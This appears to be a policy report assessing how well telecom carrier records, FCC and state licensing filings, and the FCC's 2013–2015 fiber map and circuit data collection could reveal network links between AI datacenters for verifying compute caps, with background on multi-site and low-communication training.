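# Telecom carrier records and regulatory filings as evidence of network capacity between AI datacenters

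## How datacenters are linked and what a record would have to show

A telecom carrier is a company that sells other companies the means to move data between places. The records of these sales are licenses, capacity contracts, network maps, and the filings that regulators collect. They matter to AI policy because AI datacenters, the buildings that house the specialised chips on which developers train AI models, can exchange data over optical fiber and work on a single model together. A high-capacity connection between two datacenters in different places is called an inter-site link. Some inter-site links run over a carrier's fiber, while others belong to a private network, which an organisation runs for its own traffic and does not offer to the public.

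Interest in these links comes from proposals to limit computing power. A government could cap the chips or electricity at any one site, since a very large datacenter is hard to hide. But ten sites just under the cap add up to almost ten times the cap, if fiber joins them well enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected advances in training methods to let many datacenters act as one, and warned that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. They propose, among other checks, limiting how much data may flow in and out of a group of chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported a similar worry, that spreading training across sites would make it harder for governments to know who has the computing power for a frontier model.

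### Training across several sites

Google has trained models across multiple datacenters since at least 2023. In *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, the company said that it trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, this way and that its network was fast enough for synchronous training, in which all the chips finish a step and pool their results before any starts the next. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same practice for a later model, with several groups of 8,960 chips spread over multiple datacenters. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), that run achieved a "goodput" (the rate of effective training progress) of 93%, against 97% for the first Gemini generation at a smaller scale. Hardware failures also lower goodput, so the 93% figure doesn't isolate the effect of distance, but it shows that a run over several datacenters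 can be efficient.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that neither Google nor OpenAI, which trained GPT-4.5 across several datacenters, has published the distances between the datacenters it used. The research group Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four buildings close together, possibly on a single campus. If so, Google's reports are weak evidence about long links.

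Three other cases give better evidence on distance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites a test in which NVIDIA trained a model of 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) between two datacenters 1,000 km apart. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) describes a project in China, DeepLink, that joined datacenters in two cities more than 1,500 km apart to train a model of over 100 billion parameters. Microsoft has joined sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to run as one system, and GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart.

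Developers link datacenters mostly to get enough electricity. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that large training jobs are outpacing the power and space of any single facility, and Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes Google, Cisco and Marvell pursuing networks that join clusters across regions. Developers therefore have a reason to build links between sites whether or not anyone ever caps individual sites. For a monitor, this means that links will be common and most will have an innocent explanation.

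### How much data the sites exchange

The usual way to train one model across several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of a batch of training data to compute a gradient, a list of corrections with one entry for every parameter. The sites then combine their gradients, update their copies identically and start on the next batch. The amount of data in each exchange therefore depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits used for each. Doubling the number of chips at a site does not by itself change that amount.

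Epoch AI modeled an extreme case, a training run drawing 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply, spread over 23 sites on a 4,800 km fiber network. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so one exchange at 16 bits per value comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to compute, and Epoch allows roughly a twentieth of that for the exchange. It finds that 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites would be enough, since sending the data would take about 190 milliseconds and the light would need another 24 to travel the distance. In the worst case, a 100-day run would take five days longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. Epoch still expects companies to prefer one big campus where they can get enough power.

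A simulation by researchers at Corning, which makes optical fiber, seems to point the other way. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, write the time to send a message as

time = (message size ÷ bandwidth) + (distance ÷ signal speed)

Adding fiber reduces the first term but not the second. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary glass fiber, and the only way to raise that speed is to use hollow-core fiber, where light travels about 50% faster. In the simulation, training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 NVIDIA H100 chips took about 26 times as long with the two sites 1,000 km apart as with the sites next to each other. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller setup improved the overlap of computing and communication by less than 1%. The Corning team puts the best distance between sites at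 10 to 100 km.

The two results differ mainly because of scheduling. The simulated sites exchange their gradients layer by layer in many small messages, so each step includes the travel time many times over. Epoch assumes a single pooled exchange per batch, set against nearly five seconds of computing. The NVIDIA and DeepLink runs suggest that software can avoid much of the problem, although *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* also warns of severe slowdowns over long, low-bandwidth connections. Distance is one drawback that engineers can trade off against others, so a thousand-kilometer route on a map is no reason to rule out a pair of datacenters.

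### From conduit to wavelength

A land link starts with a conduit, a buried pipe that often holds several companies' cables. Each cable contains glass strands, sometimes several hundred. Long-distance systems normally use the strands in pairs, one for each direction. Transmitters at each end turn data into light of many slightly different colors, called wavelengths. Each wavelength carries its own data stream and is commonly sold with a capacity of 100 to 800 gigabits per second. Other equipment combines the wavelengths onto one strand and separates them at the far end.

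Light weakens as it travels through fiber, so amplifiers have to boost it. According to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*, a 622-mile route that the carrier Zayo completed between Umatilla, Oregon, and Reno, Nevada, has 13 amplifier sites. That works out to about one every 70 km. The amplifiers sit in huts that need power and road access. These huts are about the only part of a long link, between its ends, that is visible from the surface.

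A fiber with no transmission equipment attached is dark, and a fiber with working equipment is lit. The capacity of a link is

capacity = lit fiber pairs × wavelengths per pair × data rate per wavelength

The fibers in the ground set only an upper limit on the first factor. The other two depend on the equipment at the ends and on how well the signal survives the route. An owner can multiply the capacity by replacing that equipment, without laying new fiber. Provisioned capacity (what the installed equipment can carry now) therefore needs to be distinguished from potential capacity (what the same fibers could carry with more equipment).

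One full exchange of a model with one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, is 16 terabits. A reasonable planning figure for capacity is 30 terabits per second per fiber pair, which Converge Digest's *Plans for a New 1,600-Mile Fiber Backbone Across Texas* (2025) gives as the minimum for that project. Seventy-five wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second would reach it. Epoch assumes 64 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second, or about 51 terabits per second.

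| What carries the data | Capacity (terabits per second) | Time to send 16 terabits |
|---|---|---|
| One 400-gigabit wavelength | 0.4 | 40 seconds |
| One fiber pair | 30 | about 0.5 seconds |
| All 216 pairs of a 432-strand cable | about 6,500 | about 2.5 milliseconds |

These times exclude the light's travel time. With a batch every five seconds, a single wavelength would leave the chips idle most of the time. A single fiber pair would leave them idle at most a tenth of the time, and less if the exchange overlaps with computing.

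A commercial link that opened in 2026 suggests that the figure for a fiber pair is realistic. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes two datacenters 83 km apart that WhiteFiber runs as one cluster over 12 strands of Zayo's dark fiber. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, which supplies the system's storage, gives the bandwidth as 136 terabits per second and the round trip as 0.9 milliseconds. If the 12 strands make six pairs and the bandwidth counts one direction, each pair carries about 23 terabits per second. At the link's full bandwidth, the trillion-parameter exchange would take about an eighth of a second.

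So one fiber pair in a shared cable may be enough, and that is less than half a percent of a 432-strand cable. With every pair lit, the same cable would exceed the 6 petabits per second that Epoch wanted for its 10-gigawatt run. A map or other record that shows only the cable's route between two cities is consistent with either case, and with no AI traffic at all.

Without a strand count, a published total of fiber miles gives neither the length of a network nor its capacity. A route mile is one mile of path, while a fiber mile is one mile of one strand, so each route mile of a 432-strand cable contains 432 fiber miles. Microsoft says it delivered over 120,000 new fiber miles across the United States in a year. That would be about 280 route miles of 432-strand cable, which would not reach from Wisconsin to Atlanta, or more than 800 route miles of 144-strand cable, which might.

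### Synchronising less often

All of this assumes that sites exchange data after every batch. In a family of methods that began with DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site instead trains alone for some number of steps and then shares the accumulated change in its copy of the model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original DiLoCo work extended the interval to 500 steps, which cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of 500 with only a small reduction in performance.

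Later versions also spread the traffic out over time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) split the model into 24 fragments and sent one at each step while training continued, so each fragment was sent once every 24 steps. They also tried rounding each value to 4 bits instead of 16. They calculated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight datacenters. With one-second steps, conventional training needs 198 gigabits per second and the 4-bit version of their method needs 0.84. With five-second steps, the figures are 40 and 0.17.

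Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so these figures are 200 times larger for a trillion-parameter model. Conventional training needs roughly 8 to 40 terabits per second, which takes one or two fiber pairs. The low-communication method needs about 34 to 170 gigabits per second, which fits within a single 400-gigabit wavelength. These estimates extrapolate linearly from a small model, and larger models may behave differently, but the gap between the two methods is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were substantially wrong.

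Google has also tried the method on real long-distance connections. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the company trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States on 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a level that existing internet connections between datacenters can supply without new infrastructure. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation over the same kind of connection. (The technical paper concedes that this comparison is somewhat contrived, since a serious conventional run would have arranged more bandwidth beforehand.)

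The saving barely reduced quality in Google's tests, where average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% without it. Other experiments found larger losses. Epoch AI interprets earlier DiLoCo experiments as showing that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that three supercomputer centers that exchanged updates only every 1,000 steps spent 6% of their time on communication, but their model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 at a single site. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The experiment was a proof of concept with a small model, but synchronising every 1,000 steps still seems to reduce quality a good deal more than synchronising every 24.

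Compression can help even where the interval stays short. In a simulation in *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), one modern wavelength carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second over 1,000 km, which would move a trillion parameters in about 19 seconds. At 5 bits per value, the transfer would take a little over 6 seconds. Reddy showed that 5 bits are enough on a toy problem, but no one has measured how many a large language model needs late in training.

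These methods are the main difficulty in finding AI training through telecom records. A developer that synchronises at every step over a long distance needs whole fiber pairs, which tend to leave traces, but one that accepts some loss of quality can use a connection that looks like thousands of others. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies have little reason to train over the ordinary internet while they can afford something better. A company hiding from a cap would have a reason, though, and might well accept the loss of quality.

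### Four ways to obtain a link

A developer can build its own link, which means arranging the right to lay conduit or cable along the whole path. It can take an IRU, an indefeasible right of use, which is a long-term right to particular fibers or capacity, usually paid for largely in advance. It can lease dark fiber for a shorter period and attach its own equipment. Or it can buy a lit service, meaning transmission at a stated data rate over equipment that the carrier runs. (IRUs exist for lit capacity too; the kind that matters most here is the IRU on dark fiber.)

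| Way | Who runs the equipment | Who holds the paperwork | What the seller knows about capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The developer | The developer, its contractors, and the landowners and authorities that grant passage | There is no seller |
| IRU on dark fiber | The developer | Carrier and developer both hold the contract and strand assignments; the developer alone holds its equipment orders | The number of strands |
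| Lease of dark fiber | The developer | As for an IRU, plus regular invoices | The number of strands |
| Lit service | The carrier | The carrier holds the order, both addresses, the data rate, the start date and the bills; the developer has copies of most of these | The data rate sold |

The carrier knows most about the smallest purchases. When it sells a 400-gigabit wavelength, it knows the endpoints and the data rate because it operates the wavelength. When it provides twelve dark strands, it knows which strands they are and often little more. A customer who rents space in the carrier's amplifier huts reveals something about its equipment, but the carrier may not learn the data rate of the transmitters at the ends. Carrier records may contain nothing about a link that a developer builds itself.

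Data Center Frontier reports from Zayo's sales data that demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled in 2025, and that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other carriers made 95% of long-haul fiber purchases from Zayo. Datacenter customers' purchases of wavelength capacity rose by a factor of 2.6. Smaller AI cloud companies seldom own a long-distance network and depend more on buying capacity from carriers, so carrier files probably describe them better than they describe Microsoft or Google.

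One link can combine several of these methods. A developer might hold an IRU on the long middle stretch, lease strands from a city network at one end and lay its own fibre over the last mile at the other. Three or four organisations would then each hold part of the paperwork, and possibly only the developer could tell that the parts describe one link.

### Six questions for any record

A license, a contract or a regulator's database can describe one feature of a link in detail and omit the rest. Six questions help show how these records differ in what they cover.

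1. Does the link exist? Conduit in the ground, or a contract for fiber, shows that someone could make a connection. It takes equipment at both ends to make one. Companies also buy ahead of need: analysts at the research firm TeleGeography, in a podcast that Bryan (2026), in *The AI Revolution and the Physical Internet*, summarises, explain that network providers are securing fiber now as insurance against an uncertain future.

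2. Where does it end? Carriers announce routes by city, such as Columbus to Indianapolis. An inter-site link ends in particular buildings, and the last few miles may belong to a different company from the rest.

3. Who uses it? The name on a contract may be that of another carrier, which resells the fiber, or of a landlord or subsidiary. Where several customers share a cable, the record has to go down to the strand, and for lit services to the wavelength.

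4. What is its capacity? A strand count gives potential capacity, once the reader assumes a figure per pair. Only an equipment inventory or a service order gives provisioned capacity. The trillion-parameter example shows how much hangs on this: the same route can mean 40 seconds per exchange or half a second.

5. When did it start? A link has several dates, among them those of construction, signature, delivery of the fiber and first use, and years can separate them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that the company laid some cables for its AI network new and had acquired others years earlier, which it then repurposed. The acquisition papers for those older cables would carry a date from before the AI network existed.

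6. Who may see the record? Anyone can read a published filing. Regulator-held data, which carriers must hand to a regulator, mostly stays unpublished, and a private contract may never leave the two parties. A perfect record that no inspector can open is worth less than a rough one on a public website.

The first four questions also give a way to measure completeness, the share of real links that a record contains. Completeness needs a separate figure for route, endpoints, user and capacity, because a source can cover one almost fully and another not at all. For example, a good conduit map might show almost every route in a country but name no users.

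## United States licensing: why a new fiber line may leave no federal filing

For several decades, telephone companies in the United States had to apply to the federal government before building a long-distance line. The application listed the line's two endpoints and the planned equipment, and included a map or sketch. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telecommunications, no longer asks for any of this for domestic lines. A carrier can now lay fiber across several states, fill it with wavelengths and sell them to an AI developer without telling the FCC that the line exists.

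### What carriers once had to file

The old requirement comes from section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, which is still in force. A carrier may not build, acquire or operate an interstate line until the FCC certifies that "the present or future public convenience and necessity" require it. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 402(b)(2)(A) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1997) explains that Congress wanted to stop monopolies from building unneeded lines and charging captive telephone customers for them.

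The FCC needed details of each project to judge whether it was necessary. A full application named the points that the new facilities would connect and described both the additions and the carrier's existing facilities between those points. It also covered the types of service, the carrier's present and expected needs, and how other companies already served the area. Any of these details would help someone looking for inter-site links today.

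Carriers once had to file for added capacity as well as for new construction. In 1943 Congress defined a line as "any channel of communication", and the FCC took this to include channels that a carrier creates electronically on wires it already has. Carriers therefore needed approval before installing multiplexing equipment, which puts several channels on one physical line. The FCC once rejected AT&T's tariff for a packet-switching service because AT&T had no section 214 approval for the equipment. The devices that put many wavelengths on one fiber are also multiplexers, so on that reading a carrier would have had to file when it raised the provisioned capacity of an existing fiber.

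The archive was never complete, though. Well before 1997 the FCC had given blanket authority to "non-dominant" carriers, which had little control over prices because they faced competition. This exempted the competitive long-distance companies from filing, so mainly the local telephone monopolies still had to file. By 1997 the FCC counted 255 respondents to its section 214 paperwork rules and estimated 10 hours of work for each. It also admitted that neither the public nor its own staff had made much use of the periodic reports on small projects.

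### The blanket authority of 1999

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 exempted the "extension of any line" from section 214 but left new lines subject to it. The FCC first proposed to excuse most carriers from applying and keep a shorter application for the rest. Two years later, *Section 214 Deregulated Entry Requirements and Streamlined Exit Requirements* (1999) gave all domestic carriers permission in advance, in a rule that took effect on August 23, 1999. Under the rule, 47 CFR 63.01, any company that would be a domestic interstate common carrier may serve any domestic point and "construct, acquire, or operate any domestic transmission line". It needs FCC licenses only for radio frequencies.

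The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority for all domestic common carriers* lists an amendment from April 2002, and its current wording is "construct or operate", without the earlier "acquire". Carriers still don't have to apply to buy or lease fiber. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) describes the blanket authority as covering purchases and leases of lines. Takeovers of whole carriers do need approval, as the FCC (2001) made clear in a ruling.

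The FCC gave carriers blanket permission under section 214, rather than ceasing to enforce the section against them, because it can withdraw a permission from a carrier that abuses it. On national security grounds, it has since revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021 and of three other Chinese-controlled carriers in 2022. The FCC therefore has a strong sanction against domestic carriers, even though it knows very little about their lines.

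The FCC could probably require some applications again by changing its own rule, because Congress never repealed the requirement for new lines. Carriers would object. In 1997 the FCC said one drawback of the old system was that applicants had to reveal competitively sensitive plans to rivals.

A few domestic filings remain after the change. A carrier must comply with the FCC's environmental rules before it builds a line that may have a significant environmental effect. Complying could reveal the line's route, but Law360's *FCC Eases Federal Enviro Reviews Of Broadband Projects* describes a September 2026 vote to cut back such reviews substantially. Carriers also report their revenue each year on a form that supports telephone subsidies, but the form covers the whole company rather than individual lines.

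Under the 1999 rules, a carrier that wanted to end a service had to tell the FCC the planned date, the area and the type of service. Entering a market takes less paperwork, so federal files may record the end of a service but not its start.

### Who counts as a carrier

Section 214 applies only to common carriers, which the Communications Act defines as companies that carry communications "for hire". A company that builds fiber for its own traffic has no customers for that fiber, so it falls outside the definition. Even in 1990, it would not have had to file a section 214 application with the FCC.

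A company can sell capacity without being a common carrier. Under the leading test, from a federal appeals court's 1976 decision in *NARUC v. FCC*, a common carrier holds itself out to serve all the customers it is able to serve, while a private carrier decides case by case whether to deal and on what terms. Large fiber sales tend to look like private carriage, since buyers negotiate the route, the number of strands and the price.

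Dark fiber has been especially hard to classify. Compute Law Blog's *Fiber and network connection agreements for AI data centers*, by a graduate law student, describes it as a facility rather than a telecommunications service, so an IRU or lease does not by itself bring a company under common-carrier rules. That is roughly right, but the FCC once treated dark fiber that several Bell telephone companies sold under individual contracts as a common-carrier service. In *Southwestern Bell v. FCC* (1994), an appeals court rejected the FCC's reasoning because filing individual contracts with the agency did not prove that the companies were offering the fiber to everyone. Whether common-carrier rules apply to dark fiber can therefore depend partly on whether the seller offers it to everyone.

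Another gap is services and facilities based on the Internet Protocol. The FCC stated in 2026 that it currently interprets section 214 to cover them only if it has specifically extended the rules to them.

Inter-site links generally leave no section 214 filing, whichever category applies. Section 214 doesn't cover a link that a developer builds for itself, and it probably doesn't cover a privately negotiated dark-fiber deal either. It does cover a wavelength from a common carrier, but under the blanket authority nobody files anything. The categories would matter again only if the FCC brought back applications, and a developer could then avoid applying by owning the fiber.

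A network can also change categories without any change to the cable. The Fiber Broadband Association's *Regional Data Centers Continue Middle Mile Investments* (2026) reports that datacenter operators increasingly build fiber between their own sites, partly because they can lease what they don't use. One of these operators, US Signal, is building more than 1,000 miles across Ohio and Indiana.

### Contract filings and national totals

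Section 211 of the same Act looks more promising at first because it requires carriers to file copies of their contracts with other carriers about traffic the Act covers. The FCC can also demand other contracts or exempt minor ones. Carriers often lease fiber from one another, so a full set of these contracts would be valuable.

Little of the duty remains for domestic fiber. The FCC's rule, 47 CFR 43.51, has exempted domestic carriers that the FCC classes as non-dominant, which include competitive sellers. The rule covers agreements to exchange services and route traffic. A sale of dark strands to a cloud company is not a contract between two carriers unless the company buys through a subsidiary that is itself a carrier. Section 211 still lets the FCC ask for contracts, but the FCC would have to choose to do so.

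Contracts made inside datacenters are no easier to find. Compute Law Blog's *Peering and network design agreements for AI data centers* notes that private agreements to exchange traffic generally aren't filed with any regulator. Telephone companies are an exception because they must file interconnection agreements with state commissions, but those agreements are poor evidence of bulk transfers between two AI sites. Some fiber contracts do appear in securities filings.

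The FCC's staff also used to publish national figures in a series called *Fiber Deployment Update*, which reportedly gave route miles, fiber miles and the share of fiber lit for each carrier. The series appears to have ended with the figures for the end of 1998, shortly before the blanket authority took effect.

Route miles, fiber miles and the share of fiber that is lit are more useful together than a total of fiber miles alone. For example, if a hypothetical carrier had 10,000 route miles and 480,000 fiber miles, its cables would average 48 strands, and if half the fiber were lit, an average of 24 strands would be in use. But a national average doesn't show how many strands are lit between two particular cities or buildings, because a carrier might have lit every strand on one busy route and almost none on another. The FCC collected detailed fiber maps only once, in 2015.

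### Certificates from the states

Many states have their own licensing laws, and some utility commissions still certify carriers one by one. In Indiana, Midwest Fiber Networks applied on April 1, 2026, and the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission issued its *Order of the Commission* (2026) about two months later. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Notice to the Public of an Application by Virginia Fiber Express Networks* (2026) concerns a similar request, for statewide authority.

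Middle Mile Infrastructure, a Meta subsidiary, is a good test of what such files contain because Meta has publicly described its purpose. In *Building backbone network infrastructure*, Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced new long-haul fiber between its datacenters in Ohio, Virginia and North Carolina. It would keep part of the capacity and sell the rest through Middle Mile Infrastructure, which would operate as a wholesaler "or, where necessary, as a telecommunications carrier".

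South Dakota's utility commission received Middle Mile Infrastructure's *Application for the Certificate of Authority for Interexchange Service* in September 2021. The form requires a map or description "indicating with particularity" the area the applicant will serve. The company answered that it wanted authority for the entire state and that "specific service routes have not yet been determined". It offered wavelengths and other high-capacity services to large businesses and other carriers, but named no customer and gave no strand count or data rate. It referred to Facebook's annual report in place of financial statements.

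On that basis, the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission found in its *Order Granting Certificate of Authority* (2021) that the company had enough technical, financial and managerial ability. Its only condition, evidently based on rules for a different kind of telephone company, was that the company get permission before selling prepaid services such as calling cards or taking deposits from retail customers.

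The order's statement that nobody petitioned to intervene is also a small error, or at least loosely worded. The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission's *In the Matter of the Application of Middle Mile Infrastructure, LLC* (2021), the public list of filings in the case, shows that a trade association of local telephone companies petitioned to intervene on September 17 and withdrew six days later. Anyone using these cases as evidence should read the list as well as the final order.

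Tennessee's statute, like section 214, requires a utility to get a certificate of public convenience and necessity before it begins building a line in territory that another utility already serves. For a competing telecommunications provider, however, the state commission examines only whether the applicant will follow the rules and has the managerial, financial and technical ability to provide the service.

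The staff asked only about those points. Foster (2021), who headed the commission's utilities division, asked whether the company would have facilities in Tennessee and whether Facebook would fund it, and requested a $20,000 bond. He did not ask where the facilities would go. The case took almost a year. The Tennessee Public Utility Commission's *Initial Order Granting Certificate of Public Convenience and Necessity* (2022) describes a service "throughout the State of Tennessee" that uses owned and leased facilities, but it gives no route, endpoint or capacity.

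Route details came out at a press conference instead. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook Will Begin Selling Wholesale Fiber Capacity* reports that one of the new lines would run from Ashburn, Virginia, to New Albany, Ohio, including 275 miles in West Virginia.

One useful item in the state files is a list of the other states where the company held certificates. In September 2021 these were North Carolina, Ohio, Indiana, Georgia, Kentucky and Illinois. By May 2022 the company had added Wyoming, South Dakota, Nevada and Minnesota, and had requests pending in Arizona and Oklahoma. The list gives a rough idea of where Meta wanted to be free to build or sell.

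It is a poor map of where the fiber runs, though. Virginia and West Virginia are missing, although the Ashburn line was to cross both. So are New Mexico and Texas, where Facebook had already built a 200-mile cable to connect two datacenters. Perhaps those states required no certificate for what the company was doing, or perhaps another subsidiary owned the fiber. Either way, a missing certificate is no evidence that a state has no line. South Dakota issued its certificate before the company had chosen any routes, so a certificate doesn't prove that a line exists either.

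One likely reason for Meta to seek carrier status is that federal law gives telecommunications carriers a right to use utilities' poles, conduits and rights of way, a right that purely private builders lack. If so, state files will overrepresent companies that need such access or want to sell spare capacity, because a developer that already has a route and keeps all its fiber for itself has less reason to apply.

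### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent FCC decisions require carriers to report more about their ownership and less about their networks. In January 2026 the FCC adopted *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026), which requires holders of many kinds of FCC approval to attest whether a foreign adversary owns or controls them. *FCC Finalizes Broad Foreign Adversary Control Reporting Rules For FCC Regulatees* (Marashlian, 2026) dates the final rule's publication to April 10. The rule covers domestic section 214 authority, so even carriers that never had to apply for permission must now report on their ownership. The attestations are public and could serve as a list of carriers, but they don't describe the carriers' lines.

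In March 2026 the FCC removed filing requirements under its rules on disclosing network changes and simplified applications to discontinue older services. An October 2025 proposal would end some of local telephone companies' interconnection duties by the end of 2028. The March changes reduce what carriers must file about their networks, and the proposal would reduce it further, but neither removes a record that would have identified a link between AI datacenters.

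The FCC proposal most relevant to datacenters, dated April 30, 2026, would deny blanket authority to companies on the agency's Covered List, which names equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC says that "there is no application" through which it can currently assess such a company before it starts domestic service. A listed company would have to apply individually, probably with details of its owners, as international carriers do.

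The FCC is also considering whether to forbid carriers to connect with listed companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes datacenters among the facilities such a ban would cover. In its own text, the FCC asks for public comment on that part. The think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) supported both measures in July.

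A ban would require carriers to find out who operates the datacenters they connect to, and some would presumably keep records to prove it. This would produce new and useful information about endpoints, but only for a short list of mostly Chinese companies. The proposal would not have carriers report their other datacenter connections.

### Answers to the six questions

The table compares the old application with the federal and state paperwork that a new line can produce today. The first column applies only to carriers that had no blanket authority before 1999.

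| Question | Full section 214 application | Federal filings under blanket authority | State certificate, as in Meta's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link exist? | Shows a specific plan to build | No answer | Shows permission to operate, perhaps with no line planned |
| Where does it end? | Names the points and includes a map or sketch | No answer | Names the state |
| Who uses it? | Names the carrier and its types of service | Names the carrier and any foreign adversary control | Names the carrier, its parent and broad classes of customer |
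| What is its capacity? | Describes new and existing facilities | No answer | Names a type of service, with no quantity |
| When did it start? | Gives a date before construction | No answer | Gives the dates of application and approval |
| Who may see the record? | The public, including rivals | The public, for ownership attestations | The public, apart from confidential items |

Today's licensing records, both federal and state, therefore contain almost nothing about a line's route, endpoints or capacity. They are somewhat more useful for identifying its user. Few people would connect the name Middle Mile Infrastructure with Meta, but the connection appears on the first page of the state files. An investigator who finds that name on a conduit permit or a fiber contract can use those files to learn whose network it is.

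## The FCC's one-time collection of fiber maps and circuit records

In December 2012 the FCC voted to make companies hand over many of the details that its licensing files lack: maps of their fiber, lists of the buildings it reached and monthly bills for individual circuits. Most of the data covered 2013, and the last filings were due on February 27, 2015. The FCC wanted the data for regulating prices and planned to collect it only once. The collection is the closest American test of what a regulator can make carriers disclose about their networks and who may see it.

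The collection covered "special access", an old regulatory name for dedicated lines between fixed points. The FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Special Access Data Collection* (2014) sets the minimum data rate at 1.5 megabits per second in each direction and includes dedicated paths between two end users. A wavelength that a carrier sells between two datacenters easily meets both criteria.

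At the time, the FCC capped what many incumbent local telephone companies could charge for such lines. It loosened the cap in areas where rivals had installed enough equipment in the incumbents' buildings, but suspended that test in August 2012 because it was a poor guide to competition. The FCC's *Comprehensive Market Data Collection for Interstate Special Access Services* (2013), which justifies the collection to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), argues that competition can differ from one building to the next, so citywide figures would not be enough. The FCC also rejected a sample because a representative one would have covered nearly the whole country anyway.

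### What companies had to file

Carriers had to list the buildings and other structures they connected and the bandwidth they sold at each. They also identified their customers and filed billing records that listed each charge on each circuit, linked by circuit number. The records covered transport between a carrier's own facilities as well as the last stretch to the customer.

Only "competitive providers", meaning companies that sold or could sell dedicated lines in an incumbent's area, had to submit fiber maps. An incumbent did not have to map fiber in its own territory, but it did have to map its fiber in any other incumbent's territory where it competed. The maps therefore left out much of the largest telephone companies' fiber.

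Most competitive providers had to map both last-mile fiber, which runs to customers, and middle-mile fiber, which connects the provider's own facilities. Cable companies in their franchise areas had to map only middle-mile fiber. The FCC asked for the streets and paths the fiber followed, at a scale of 1:24,000, but not its exact position in the street. Providers also had to give the coordinates of the points where they connected to other networks, accurate to 0.0005 degrees (about 55 meters of latitude), and the year each point began operating.

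The collection partly covered dark fiber. A connection only had to be capable of carrying a dedicated service, so unlit fiber into a building counted and companies that supplied dark fiber had to file. But the FCC let these companies enter a bandwidth of zero and did not ask for bills or revenue from dark fiber. The companies also left out connections they had leased to someone else under an indefeasible right of use (IRU), unless they kept other strands to the same building. The IRU holder would report the connection if it was itself a competitive provider, but a connection leased to a cloud company that sold no transmission might have gone unreported.

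Private networks had no automatic exemption. The FCC's staff answered "No" when asked whether a company that serves its own facilities over its own fiber is exempt, but added only that such a company "may still be required" to file. This goes further than section 214, which doesn't cover private networks. A developer could still argue that it was neither a provider nor a purchaser.

### Reports from buyers as well as sellers

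Large buyers had to file too. The FCC explained that overlapping questions let its analysts check buyers' answers against sellers'. If a buyer reports spending $10 million on dedicated lines but the sellers' bills to that buyer total $7 million, either a seller has left out some circuits or the buyer has counted something that doesn't belong, and the analyst knows which companies to ask. With both sides filing, analysts would miss a purchase only if the buyer and the seller both omitted it, whereas an omission by the seller alone could pass unnoticed if only sellers filed.

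OMB weakened the check before anyone filed. As a condition of approval, it had the FCC exempt buyers that spent less than $5 million in 2013 on dedicated services in the areas covered. It also had the FCC make all but nine of the 29 questions for buyers voluntary. These questions came in two sets, one for mobile phone companies and one for all other buyers. Mobile companies still had to list the sites they connected. Other buyers had to report their total spending, which can show that something is missing but not which circuit.

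Cloud companies may not have had to answer the buyers' questions, because the FCC excused end users that provide an "information service", such as internet access, unless they came under its authority for some other reason. The FCC accepted such gaps because its price analysis relied mainly on the sellers' data, and it wrote that the buyers' data "need not, and indeed cannot, be comprehensive".

Two-sided reporting also does little to verify the links that large AI developers prefer. A company that builds its own fiber has no seller whose report could be checked against its own. Dark fiber does have a seller, but sellers reported no revenue that could be compared with buyers' spending.

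### Legal force and cost

The FCC cited several sections of the Communications Act as authority to collect the data. Sections 201 and 202 require reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, and section 218 lets the agency obtain from carriers the information it needs for its work. For companies that are not common carriers, it cited section 1, which covers interstate communication by wire or radio generally. It reported that the parties broadly agreed it had this authority.

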